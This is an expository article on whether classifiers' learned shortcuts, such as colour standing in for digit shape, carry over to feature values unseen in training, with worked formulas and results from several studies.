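# Do learned shortcuts carry over to feature values never seen in training?

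## What does it mean for a shortcut to carry over to an unseen value?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, such as photographs to animal species. Developers collect examples, label them correctly, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. If an incidental property of the examples correlates with the labels, the trained program (the model) can get the labels right by tracking that property instead of the one the developers intended. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) repeats the standard example, in which a classifier trained on photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand tends to label a cow in the desert as a camel.

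A simpler case uses MNIST, a public collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Suppose a researcher tints every 3 red and every 7 blue, then trains a classifier to tell the two digits apart. The classifier soon gets nearly every image right, but it may have learned either the shapes or the colours, and the researcher can't tell which from its accuracy on images tinted the same way. The researcher then tests the classifier on a 3 tinted green, a colour that never appeared in training.

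In this example, the digit's shape is the *intended feature*, the property that the label is about. Colour is the *spurious feature*, which goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that predicts the label from the spurious feature. A *value* is one setting of a feature, such as red or blue for colour, and an *unseen value* is a value of the spurious feature that never appears in the training data, such as green. The shortcut carries over to green if the model's answers on green digits still come from the link it learned between colours and digits.

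A model does not necessarily learn a shortcut from every spurious correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a label y and an attribute value a as spuriously correlated whenever P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data, but notes that the trained model may rely on only some of these attributes. An experimenter therefore has to check that the model uses colour at all before testing whether that use extends to unseen colours.

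The word "spurious" is also partly subjective. In statistics it means non-causal. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition, while 126 called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data and 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. They conclude that the label mostly reflects what the developer wanted. Someone building a colour detector would want the model to use colour and would consider the digit's shape spurious.

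### Why ordinary training absorbs the link

Ordinary training minimises average error. For N examples, with inputs x and labels y, it looks for the model f with the smallest value of

(1/N) × Σ loss(f(x), y),

where the loss is a penalty that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The spurious feature does not appear in this formula as something to avoid. As Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out, a model that minimises the average will favour the spurious feature when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the alternative. There is nothing irrational in that. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, give the example of chairs: if every chair in the data is red, redness is a perfectly good rule for spotting chairs, and only when some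 chairs are not red, while all of them have backs and legs, do the data give a reason to discount it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied one small network whose inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers agree, so neither predicts it alone. The third number is spurious and equals the label in almost every example. They proved that the network learns the third number first, exponentially fast, and that this suppresses learning of the first two. When examples where the third number differs from the label become rare enough as d grows, accuracy tends to 0% on those examples and to 100% on the rest. This happens even with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn the intended feature if the spurious one were absent.

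Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the same preference through a trade-off. Their idealised learner picks the model with the smallest sum of two quantities, both in bits: the length of the model's own description, and the number of training examples times the average extra bits needed to encode each label with the model's help. A model that uses colour has a shorter description than one that uses shape, so the learner picks colour when there are few examples. With more examples, the second quantity matters more, and the learner switches to shape if shape predicts the labels better. In experiments on coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which real networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

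The proviso matters for the red 3s and blue 7s. Colour predicts every label in that data, so the second cost gives shape no advantage at any N. On this account, more data of the same kind will never stop the model from relying on colour.

### Three tests

After a model has trained on images in which colour is linked to the label, a researcher can recolour the test images in three ways. Ahmed and colleagues describe all three for coloured digits, using their own names for them.

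| Test | Spurious value on each test image | A test 3 is | Answer from "red means 3, blue means 7" | Name in Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | the one its class had in training | red | 3 | in-distribution |
| Swapped | one that belonged to another class | blue | 7 | systematic shift |
| Unseen | one that occurs nowhere in training | green | none | non-systematic shift |

On the matched test, the shape and the colour shortcut give the same answer, so a model could score high using either. On the swapped test they conflict, and a model that uses only colour gets everything wrong. The shortcut as stated doesn't cover green, so it doesn't predict how such a model will score on the unseen test.

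Much of the best-known evidence on coloured digits comes from swapped tests. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) used a version of MNIST in which the model sorts digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour correlates with the label in training, and the test set reverses the direction of that correlation. A model trained in the ordinary way fails this test because it relies on colour. That is good evidence that the model learned a shortcut, but every colour in the test was familiar, so the result doesn't show how a model would treat a colour it had never seen, as with the green 3.

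### Two situations that resemble an unseen value

A blue 3 is a new combination for the model, which has seen both blue and the shape of a 3 in training, but not together. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) shows that a network can do much worse on a new combination than on a new value. The researchers trained a small network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the incidental feature. When no training review contained the word, its presence was a new value, and the network classified reviews containing it with 84% accuracy. When half the training reviews of one sentiment contained it and none of the other did, its presence in a review of the other sentiment was a new combination, and accuracy on those reviews fell to 30.1%.

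In the condition with the 84% result, the word was missing from every training review, positive and negative alike. The incidental feature had only one value, so there was no link to learn and no shortcut to carry over. The result is therefore not evidence of how shortcuts behave on unseen values. The green 3 is a harder case, because the model has already learned to attend to colour before the new colour appears.

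The other case easily confused with an unseen spurious value is a new class shown with a familiar one. Ahmed and colleagues hold one digit out of training and then show it in the training colours. For example, a model trained only on 3s and 7s might be shown a red 9. The shortcut predicts "3", but none of the classes the model can choose is correct. Ahmed and colleagues score the model on whether its confidence drops. With an unseen value, one of the classes is correct, and the shape is enough to identify it.

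### Four possible responses

A standard classifier scores only the classes it was trained on, with no option for "unfamiliar colour", so it will label the green 3 as a 3 or a 7. It can arrive at that label in four ways.

The model may use shape, the intended feature. Even a model that relied on colour in training can do this if it also learned something about shape. Marty and colleagues saw networks move gradually from one feature to the other as the dataset grew, and suggest that a network near the crossover may use both.

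The network may give a default answer. If it ignores shape and green triggers neither its response to red nor its response to blue, the rest of the network determines the output, and it assigns all green digits to the same class. With K equally common classes, this is right 1/K of the time, the same accuracy as random guessing (*chance level*).

In *transfer by resemblance*, the model treats the unseen value like the most similar value from training. Orange is closer to red than to blue, so the model labels an orange 7 as a 3. Psychologists know this pattern well from animals and people. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) cite Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at sounds similar to the one that had announced food. They also note that a response to a 400 Hz tone spreads more strongly to a 350 Hz tone than to a 200 Hz tone.

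In *transfer by rule*, the model has learned a general rule that links values to labels, and it applies that rule to unseen values.

The shortcut carries over only in these last two cases. When a model falls back on a default, its shortcut has kept it from learning to use the shape, but the model is no longer applying that shortcut.

### Arbitrary pairings and pairings with a rule

Whether transfer by rule is possible depends on the training data. Pairing red with 3 and blue with 7 is arbitrary, since the researcher could have swapped the colours and had an equally good training set. These pairings don't determine which digit should go with green. If the model calls a green 3 a 7, it has misclassified the digit, but it has not misapplied the shortcut, because there was no correct way to apply it to green. The model may still treat orange like red because the colours are similar, though how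 strongly depends on how it represents colour.

In some of Marty and colleagues' experiments, each image carries a watermark, a random pattern of pixels along its right edge that indicates which of several data sources the image came from. Each source has its own link between colour and label, so knowing the source helps to predict the label. Because the patterns are random, a network can exploit them only by memorising each one, and the more patterns there were, the more data it took before networks relied on them. Memorising these patterns would not help a network identify the source of an image with a new random pattern.

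An ordered pairing is different. Suppose the task is to sort digits into small and large, and in training the small ones have light backgrounds and the large ones dark backgrounds. A background darker than any in the training set now has an obvious answer, "large". Order of this kind is common where the label is a quantity. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, study spurious links in regression, the prediction of continuous numbers, and propose a method that exploits similarity among spurious attributes and nearness among labels. Nearness between labels has no counterpart when the labels are arbitrary class names. (Their stated aim is to perform well on all combinations of attribute and label, which is a matter of recombined values more than of unseen ones.)

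With an ordered pairing, though, resemblance and rule usually give the same answer, because the very dark background is also most similar to the other dark ones. With a coded pairing, they can give different answers. For example, each training image might have a serial number printed in the corner, with a last figure that always equals the digit shown. A model trained on many such images is then shown a 3 with the unseen serial number 6617. If 6613 occurred in training, on another 3, the two numbers look nearly identical, so resemblance favours "3", while the rule gives "7".

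Taylor and colleagues describe a 1998 human experiment by Shanks and Darby with the same logic. Participants learned which foods caused an allergic reaction, singly or in pairs. The outcomes followed a hidden rule that foods that caused a reaction alone were safe in combination, and vice versa. When shown a new pair of foods that had each caused a reaction alone, some participants went by similarity and predicted a reaction. Others had found the rule and predicted that the pair was safe. Psychologists disagree on whether these are two mechanisms, since some regard rule use as similarity judged on a single dimension. That view is hard to rule out, because a model that compared the serial numbers by their last digit alone would behave exactly as if it knew the rule.

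### The formal definition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, have a name for the appearance of unseen values at test time: *attribute generalization*. "Attribute" is their word for properties such as colour that are not specific to the label. They describe each input x as made up of core features c, which represent the label, and attributes a, and use Bayes' theorem to write the classification model as

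P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

The first factor is the relation between core features and label, which they assume is the same in training and at test. Attributes enter through the middle factor, which is above 1 when a value appears more often with label y than it does in general. The last factor reflects how common each class is.

In their scheme, a *spurious correlation* means that P(a | y, c) is much larger than P(a | c) in training, while the two are equal at test. Red is far more common among 3s than among all digits, so the middle factor is large and raises the model's confidence in "3" whenever red appears. Attribute generalization means, in their words, that certain attributes are "totally missing" from the training distribution but present in the test distribution. Formally, P(a | y, c) = 0 in training for every a in a set of unseen values, while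 P(a | y, c) > 0 for all values at test.

The first definition concerns how values are paired with labels, whereas the second concerns which values occur at all. Attribute generalization can therefore arise with no spurious link in the training data, as in the film reviews that never contained the word "film". When a value is absent from every class, the middle factor becomes 0 divided by 0, so the expression that explains the model's overconfidence on red digits is undefined for green ones, much as the lookup table has no row for them. Yang and colleagues write that a model needs robust core features to handle unseen attributes, which is the first of the four responses. Their definition does not specify what a model without such features will do.

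Yang and colleagues measure attribute generalization more loosely than they define it. They mark a dataset as requiring it if the test set contains any subpopulation absent from training. Because they define subpopulations by attribute and label together, a new combination of familiar values could also qualify. Of the 12 datasets in their benchmark, four are marked for spurious correlations, three for attribute generalization, and none for both. The benchmark lists no attribute annotations for two of those last three, so they could contain a spurious link that nobody has measured. Across more than 10,000 trained models, Yang and colleagues found that existing methods improved on ordinary training under spurious correlations but not under attribute generalization. Testing a case like the green 3 requires a dataset with both marks, in which attribute and label are strongly linked in training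 and the test set contains attribute values never seen in training.

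## Why is low accuracy on unseen values to be expected?

Take a dataset with both marks, in which each of K equally common classes has its own colour in training. A model trained on it may rely on colour for some images and on shape for others. Its accuracy on any test is then

accuracy = s·r + (1 − s)·a,

where s is the share of test images on which the shortcut decides the answer, r is the chance that the shortcut's answer is right on those images, and a is the accuracy of the intended feature on the images that it decides.

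Colour always indicates the right class on a matched test, so r = 1, and always indicates a wrong class on a swapped test, so r = 0. On an unseen test, the class the model infers from colour may be unrelated to the true class. If the new colours are equally common in every class, the inferred class is right for one image in K, so r = 1/K, which is chance level.

Suppose that colour decides 80% of the images and that shape gives the right answer on 90% of the rest.

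| Test | r | Accuracy with K = 10 | Accuracy with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1 | 0.8 + 0.18 = 98% | 98% |
| Swapped | 0 | 0 + 0.18 = 18% | 18% |
| Unseen | 1/K | 0.08 + 0.18 = 26% | 0.40 + 0.18 = 58% |

With ten classes, a model that scores 98% on familiar pairings of digit and colour scores only 26% on new colours. Accuracy drops because the model doesn't use shape very often. The digits are no harder to read than before, and the model is still right nine times in ten when it uses shape.

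### How much better than a swapped colour?

One might expect a new colour to do far less damage than a swapped one, because a green 3 gives the model no false evidence. The formula limits the difference. If s and a are the same on both tests, then unseen accuracy minus swapped accuracy is

[s/K + (1 − s)·a] − (1 − s)·a = s/K,

and since s cannot exceed 1, the difference is at most 1/K. That is 10 percentage points with ten classes and one point with a hundred. With two classes it is 50 points, so a two-class experiment can make new colours look fairly harmless even when the model relies on colour just as heavily.

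The same subtraction shows that matched accuracy minus swapped accuracy equals s. A researcher who has both scores can therefore predict the unseen score before running the test:

unseen = swapped + (matched − swapped)/K.

In the ten-class example, this gives 18 + 80/10 = 26%. Published accuracies on coloured digits can test this prediction. If the measured accuracy is much higher, the model relied less on colour when the colour was new, recognised the shapes better than assumed, or gave colour-driven answers that were related to the class.

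### What one score leaves open

Three different models could all score 26% on ten digits in new colours. The first labels every green digit "7" when it goes by colour. It gets 98% of the true 7s right and 18% of every other digit, which averages to 26%. The second treats each new colour like the most similar trained colour, so orange digits get the label that went with red. If every digit appears equally often in every new colour, its average is also 26%. The third has no shortcut (s = 0) but reads shapes badly in unfamiliar colours, so a = 0.26. Only the second model has carried its shortcut over, by resemblance, and a researcher would have to check which labels it gives to which colours to find that out.

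*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reports a failure like that of the third model. The researchers used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and drew a line through one colour channel of every training photograph, regardless of class, so the line's brightness did not predict the class. When they made the line brighter at test time, the accuracy of a standard image network fell by at least 27%. They argue that the network had learned to use a faint copy of the photograph in that channel to recognise the object, and that the brighter line interfered with this. As a control, they trained on images in which that channel held only the line, and changing the brightness then did not affect accuracy. The unseen brightness in the first experiment therefore lowered accuracy even though the training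 data contained no link between brightness and class for the network to carry over.

High accuracy is just as ambiguous. On unseen values, r need not equal 1/K but can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the model in the example could score anything from 18% to 98%. In the images with serial numbers, the last figure of the number equals the digit shown. If the test images have new serial numbers that follow the same rule, a model that has learned the rule gets r = 1 and scores 98%, as on the matched test. From that score alone, a researcher might well conclude that the model uses the shapes. The test reveals the shortcut only if the new serial numbers break the rule, which lowers the same model's score to 18%.

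### How a new value reaches the model

Neither s nor r is a fixed property of a model. Both depend on how the new value enters it, and a linear classifier is small enough to show this by hand. Let it separate 3s from 7s by adding two terms,

score = shape term + colour term,

and answer "3" if the score is positive and "7" if it is negative. The shape term has the right sign for 90% of digits. Its size depends on how clearly the digit is drawn and ranges evenly from 0 to 2.5. Suppose that training has produced a colour term of +2 for red and −2 for blue. Colour then decides whenever the shape term is smaller than 2, which is true of 2/2.5 = 80% of digits. This is the two-class model from the table above, with s = 0.8 and a = 0.9.

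What happens to a green digit depends on the encoding, that is, on how the input represents colour as numbers.

In a *one-hot* encoding, each colour has its own input, which is 1 if the digit has that colour and 0 otherwise. The green input was 0 in every training example. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight for green stayed at its starting value, which is usually close to zero. The colour term for a green digit is therefore about 0, and the model's answer depends on shape.

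Colour could instead be a *single number*, such as the amount of red minus the amount of blue, with the training reds at +1 and the training blues at −1. A single colour weight, equal to 2, then applies to every value, so the link between colour and digit extends to new values and gets stronger beyond the training range. A faint red at 0.5 gets a colour term of +1. A vivid red at 3 gets +6, which outweighs any shape term, so the classifier labels every vivid red digit a 3.

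In an *embedding*, each colour is a list of several numbers, and similar colours have similar lists. Suppose red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 1, 0). Training that starts from zero weights builds the colour weights from the lists that occurred in training, so here they are 2 × red − 2 × blue = (2, −2, 0). A new colour's colour term is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching weight, which equals twice its similarity to red minus twice its similarity to blue. An orange of (0.8, 0, 0.6) has a colour term of +1.6, and a green of (0.1, 0.3, 0.95) has one of −0.4.

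The accuracies below assume that half the digits in each new colour are 3s, so that r = 1/2, and keep a at 0.9.

| Encoding | New colour | Colour term | s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | green | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Single number | faint red (0.5) | +1 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Single number | vivid red (3) | +6 | 1 | 50% |
| Embedding | orange | +1.6 | 0.64 | 64% |
| Embedding | green | −0.4 | 0.16 | 84% |

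Swapped accuracy in this example is 18%, so under the 1/K bound unseen accuracy is at most 68%. Three of the five rows are above 68%, and in each of them the model relied less on colour than it had with red and blue. On vivid red it relied on colour more, and accuracy is below the predicted 58%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of digits in the test. If all the orange digits were 3s, r would be 1 and accuracy on orange would be 96%.

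The one-hot result overstates the accuracy to expect on real images, because it assumes that shape and colour are separate inputs. An image classifier receives pixels, whose red, green and blue channels carry both. If the training digits use only the red and blue channels, a linear classifier learns no useful weights for the green channel, so it can detect neither the shape nor the colour of a pure green digit. It gives every green digit the same score and therefore the same default label, so its accuracy is 50%, compared with 90% in the one-hot row.

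### What sets the size of the colour term

The example assumed a colour term of 2. Nagarajan and colleagues worked out what training actually produces in a task about as simple as possible. The shape input is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, without error. The colour input is also +1 or −1 and agrees with the class with probability p. After training for a time t with an exponential loss, starting from zero, the weights are

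colour weight = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)],

shape weight = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

With p = 0.9, the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight is 0.46 at t = 10 and 0.26 at t = 100. Training a hundred times longer, to t = 10,000, only halves the ratio to 0.13. With p = 1, as for the red 3s and blue 7s, the second logarithm is ln 1 = 0, so the two weights stay equal however long training goes on.

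These formulas show how a model can pass a swapped test and still fail on an unseen value. With p = 0.9 and t = 100, shape outweighs colour on every familiar image, so the classifier gets the swapped test entirely right and s is 0. But the colour weight is still 0.26 times the shape weight, so a colour with the value 4 contributes 4 × 0.26 = 1.04 times as much as the shape does. At that value colour determines how every image is classified, and s is 1. Nagarajan and colleagues note in a footnote that how badly a classifier does on values inside and outside the trained set depends on how heavily it relies on the spurious feature. They also tested this on neural networks, using one training set with ten images that fitted the spurious link for every one that broke it, and another with equal numbers of each. The networks trained on the skewed data were less robust when the researchers changed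 the feature's strength and its correlation with the label at test time.

Their perfectly clear shapes leave out another reason for relying on colour. In real image data, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples, so it can keep its weights small by using colour for the many examples that follow the link between colour and class, and shape only for the few exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a lower bound on the colour weight in linear classifiers that separate the classes with the smallest possible weights. If the weights needed to fit the exceptions by shape are 4% as large as those needed to fit all the data by shape, the colour weight is at least 1 − 2√0.04 = 0.6, on a scale where every training example has a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Changing the colour from +1 to −1 then moves the score by at least 1.2, enough to flip the answer on the hardest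 examples. With fewer exceptions, the bound rises towards 1.

Networks behave similarly. In the small network that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied, s tends to 1 when exceptions become rare enough. In their simulations where exceptions stayed reasonably common, the network could eventually learn the intended feature and classify both groups correctly. It divided into two sets of neurons, one for the intended feature and one for the spurious number, and kept the second set. In their simplified analysis of a single neuron, the growth rate of the intended feature falls from about 0.40 to about 0.09 when exceptions fall from 10% of the data to 1%. The spurious number in their data is always +1 or −1, so they did not test larger values. But neurons that still respond to it could respond more strongly to a larger value, as in the linear example.

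### Networks that continue the trend

A linear classifier necessarily extends the link it has learned along a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a common type of network, built from ReLU units, does much the same. These units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The theorem covers very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps to minimise squared error. Along any straight path away from the origin, the output of such a network approaches a straight line. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the output became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of its variation. If a spurious feature is a single number and the output is rising with it at the edge of the training data, the output will probably keep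 rising beyond that edge.

Xu and colleagues also proved that such a network continues a straight line correctly if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In experiments where one input had the same value throughout training, the networks made wrong predictions outside the training data. A one-hot input for green is such an input, because it is always 0 in training. It did no harm in the linear classifier, but in a network it feeds through its random starting weights into hidden units that later layers have learned to use, so turning it on can change the output in ways that training never constrained. Xu and colleagues also mention spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, the data lack some combinations of features, so their condition for correct extrapolation fails and the network may extrapolate incorrectly.

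Many current networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, separately for each input, so that they always have the same average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for any infinitely wide network without it, some training data make the average output grow without limit. Including a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps the average output within a finite bound on every input. They then trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the networks without layer normalisation continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off.

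A shortcut that levels off stops getting stronger but does not disappear. If the colour term for vivid red levelled off at 2.4 instead of climbing to 6, colour would still decide 96% of the digits. The guarantee that outputs stay bounded also depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs, but the kind of training they analyse does not produce these networks.

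### Networks that drift towards a constant

Experiments on images and text have found a different pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that as inputs become less familiar, a network's output moves towards what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the best output for a network that has to give the same one for every input:

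f* = the f that minimises (1/N) × Σ loss(f, y).

With the usual classification loss, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data, so it gives each of K equally common classes a probability of 1/K. With squared error, f* is the average label.

They trained networks on eight datasets with three different losses. The test inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate small model to tell its inputs from the training inputs. That model's score is 0.5 if it can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can. Across datasets, losses and types of network, the main network's outputs were closer to f* when the inputs were less familiar.

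Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict both a value and the uncertainty around it. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted uncertainty went up, as f* requires, so they could rule out the simple explanation that all of a network's outputs get smaller on such inputs.

In the researchers' explanation, each layer of a trained network responds mostly to a few directions, the ones found in training inputs. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the output depends mainly on the network's biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. These biases roughly encode f*. When the researchers replaced the signal with zeros at one of the last layers, the output was close to f*.

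This drift in probabilities doesn't determine which label the network outputs, so it may not be the default answer that gives r = 1/K. If the output for a green 3 moves from 99% "3" to 55% "3", it is much nearer to f*, but the label is still right. If the colour signal fades faster than the shape signal, s falls and accuracy can rise above the 1/K bound. If both signals fade completely, every green digit gets the same label, which will be the most common class in training if there is one. Kang and colleagues did not plant a shortcut in their data, so their results don't show which signal would fade first.

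A network's default output on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the loss used in training. In one experiment, some networks were trained to predict a reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally likely classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As inputs became less familiar, these networks abstained more often, while ordinary classifiers trained for comparison almost never abstained.

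The drift has exceptions, and one may involve a learned shortcut. Kang and colleagues tested a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its outputs moved towards f* when they blurred the images, but moved away from f* when they added impulse noise, which scatters random specks over an image. With the noise, the estimated ages went up, and the signal inside the network grew instead of shrinking. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it applied a learned link to a kind of texture it had never seen, which is transfer by resemblance. They also found that adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, produced stronger signals and moved outputs away from f*. They say they can't yet specify when the drift will occur.

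### Where the accounts conflict

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a link should strengthen outside the training range, while Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the output should become less and less responsive. The two results are mathematically compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues follow an input as it grows without limit in a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues' theory limits the size of inputs and covers those that point in a new direction. Even the networks in that theory, which have ReLU units and no biases, double their output whenever the input doubles. So a more intense version of a familiar colour should strengthen the response, while a colour that activates none of the learned features should weaken it. Of the two ways of degrading the face photographs, blur and noise, one strengthened the response and the other weakened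 it.

Image data rarely follow a straight line, though. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to predict properties of pictured objects such as size, position and colour. For the extrapolation tests, they left values above a certain limit out of training, so a model might train on small and medium objects and then be tested on large ones. The models mostly predicted sizes within the training range, closer to the training average than the true sizes were, instead of continuing the trend beyond it. The models also made similar mistakes to one another.

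Encoding is probably part of the reason. A larger heart lights up different pixels, so it does not lie further along a line in pixel space. In the Shapes3D dataset, most of the properties were colours that always appeared in the same part of the picture, which is closer to the single-number encoding. The models there did well on missing values between trained ones but much worse on values beyond the trained range, so a favourable encoding was not enough to produce the behaviour that Xu and colleagues describe.

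The pull towards the average agrees with Kang and colleagues, since the average is the best constant under squared error. But if the whole signal had faded, predictions of every property should have got worse at once. Schott and colleagues found that when one property had an unseen value, the models still predicted the others almost as well as usual, although with more variation between models. A model could therefore misjudge a new colour and still recognise the shape, which is the intended feature. However, the comparison favours shape, because these models were trained to report every property. That encouraged them to learn shape much more than training on red 3s and blue 7s would.

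These results describe what networks typically do, whereas Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked what the training data can rule out. They studied a method that trains on several *environments*, data sources that each link the spurious features to the label in their own way. The method looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, in the hope that only intended features will qualify. If the data are a linear mixture of the features, the method works once there are more environments than spurious dimensions. With fewer environments, some solutions that use spurious features meet the method's requirement and have lower error than the solution that ignores them.

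For non-linear data, they constructed a predictor that ignores the spurious features close to the training environments and uses them everywhere else. With five training environments and 100 spurious dimensions, each with a noise level of 1, examples typically lie about 10 units from the centre of their environment. For one choice of settings in their theorem, this predictor differs from the ideal one on at most about 4 in a million training examples. In a new environment whose centre is at least 44 units from the training centres and their mirror images, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor on all but about 0.02% of examples. If the spurious link is also reversed and strong enough there, the predictor gets more than 97% of examples wrong.

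The result proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Still, it means s can be practically 0 on every familiar value and large on distant ones. A researcher who tested this predictor on swapped colours from the training range would find nothing wrong with it, and would then use the formula to predict an accuracy of a on new colours. Guaranteeing that accuracy requires either training environments that come close to covering the possible values or a reason from outside the data to think that the model behaves the same way on distant values as on near ones.

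## What happens when image classifiers meet new colours and backgrounds?

Ahmed and colleagues ran the matched, unseen and swapped tests on three datasets they built for the purpose. In the first, a network learns to name the digits 1 to 9. Each digit has its own colour (red for 3, blue for 8), and 80% of its training images have that *class colour*. The other 20% have one of ten *neutral colours*, picked at random regardless of the digit. For the unseen test, the researchers tinted the digits in ten colours that did not appear in training.

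The second dataset has nine kinds of object, such as boats, zebras and buses, cut out of photographs and pasted onto plain backgrounds in the same colours. In the third, the backgrounds are photographs of places. Most boats are on a beach, most horses in a crevasse and most buses in a ball pit, while 20% of the objects are in front of neutral scenes such as a lighthouse or a pagoda. In the unseen test, the objects appear in front of water towers, waterfalls and zen gardens.

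With ordinary training, the average accuracies over five runs were as follows.

| Dataset | Matched | Unseen | Swapped | Unseen minus swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.6% | 53.3% | 38.7% | 14.5 points |
| Objects on colours | 90.6% | 26.8% | 1.1% | 25.7 points |
| Objects on scenes | 81.1% | 45.3% | 29.2% | 16.1 points |

A network that misread 4 in 1,000 digits on the matched test misread almost half of the digits in new colours. All three scores on unseen values are well above chance, which is 11.1% with nine classes. The score for objects on swapped colours is 1.1%, far below chance, so the background colour decided nearly every answer in that test.

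### How much did the networks rely on a new colour?

If s and a are the same on both tests, the 1/K bound allows a gap of at most 11.1 points between unseen and swapped accuracy, but all three gaps are larger. This comparison applies the formula to averages from Ahmed and colleagues, who do not make it themselves. When the spurious feature's value was new, the networks therefore either relied on it less or recognised shapes better. The second explanation would be odd, since an unfamiliar colour doesn't make a digit easier to read.

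For the digits, the drop in reliance on colour can be estimated. Accuracy was 61 points higher with matched colours than with swapped ones, so class colours decided about 61% of the answers. For new colours, suppose that answers based on shape were always right and the others were right one time in nine. An accuracy of 53.3% then means that (100 − 53.3) / (100 − 11.1) = 53% of the answers were not based on shape. If the network also misread some shapes, the share was lower. The same calculation for objects on plain colours gives at most 82%, down from at least 87%.

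The neutral images are a likely reason. A neutral colour goes with every digit, so the network has to learn shapes to classify those images. But as Ahmed and colleagues point out, a class colour never appears on the wrong digit in training, so nothing in training discourages the network from using it. The simplest rule that fits all the data is to classify by colour when the colour is a class colour, and by shape otherwise. Green digits wouldn't mislead a network that followed this rule, as long as green isn't a class colour.

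The networks evidently learned something narrower than that. The matched test has the same 80/20 mix of class and neutral colours as the training data. Even if the network got every digit in a class colour right, it must have got at least 98% of the neutral ones right to score 99.6% overall. It could therefore recognise shapes almost perfectly in ten colours unrelated to the digit, but it got only 53% right in ten new ones. For objects on plain colours, the same calculation gives at least 53% on neutral backgrounds, compared with 27% on new ones.

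Transfer by resemblance may account for part of the drop. Ahmed and colleagues treated each colour as a point with red, green and blue coordinates from 0 to 255, and required every test colour to be at least 50 units from all the others. This is not a very strict rule, since the largest possible distance is 442. For example, if pure red (255, 0, 0) were a training colour, the slightly orange red (255, 50, 0) would count as new. If the network had learned to associate red with 3s, it might well call most digits of that new colour 3s. The published averages pool all ten test colours, so we can't use them to distinguish these answers from default answers or misread shapes.

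### When every training image fits the shortcut

Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, used Ahmed and colleagues' code to rebuild the digits and the scenes without neutral images. Every 3 is red, and every boat is on a beach. They also made a small dataset of two dog breeds. In training, every Tibetan mastiff wears a red necktie and every Pekingese a purple bow tie. The unseen test shows the dogs without ties, which is a new value.

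The "predicted" column below again comes from applying the formula to the matched and swapped scores, and not from the paper.

| Dataset | Classes | Matched | Swapped | Unseen, predicted | Unseen, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 100% | 0.2% | 10.2% | 16.9% |
| Objects on scenes | 9 | 73.4% | 9.8% | 16.9% | 20.6% |
| Dogs with ties | 2 | 92.1% | 62.4% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

The test set has only 101 dogs, and the formula matches their result to within one dog. With only two classes, removing the ties lowers accuracy by just 14 points, although they had determined about 30% of the answers.

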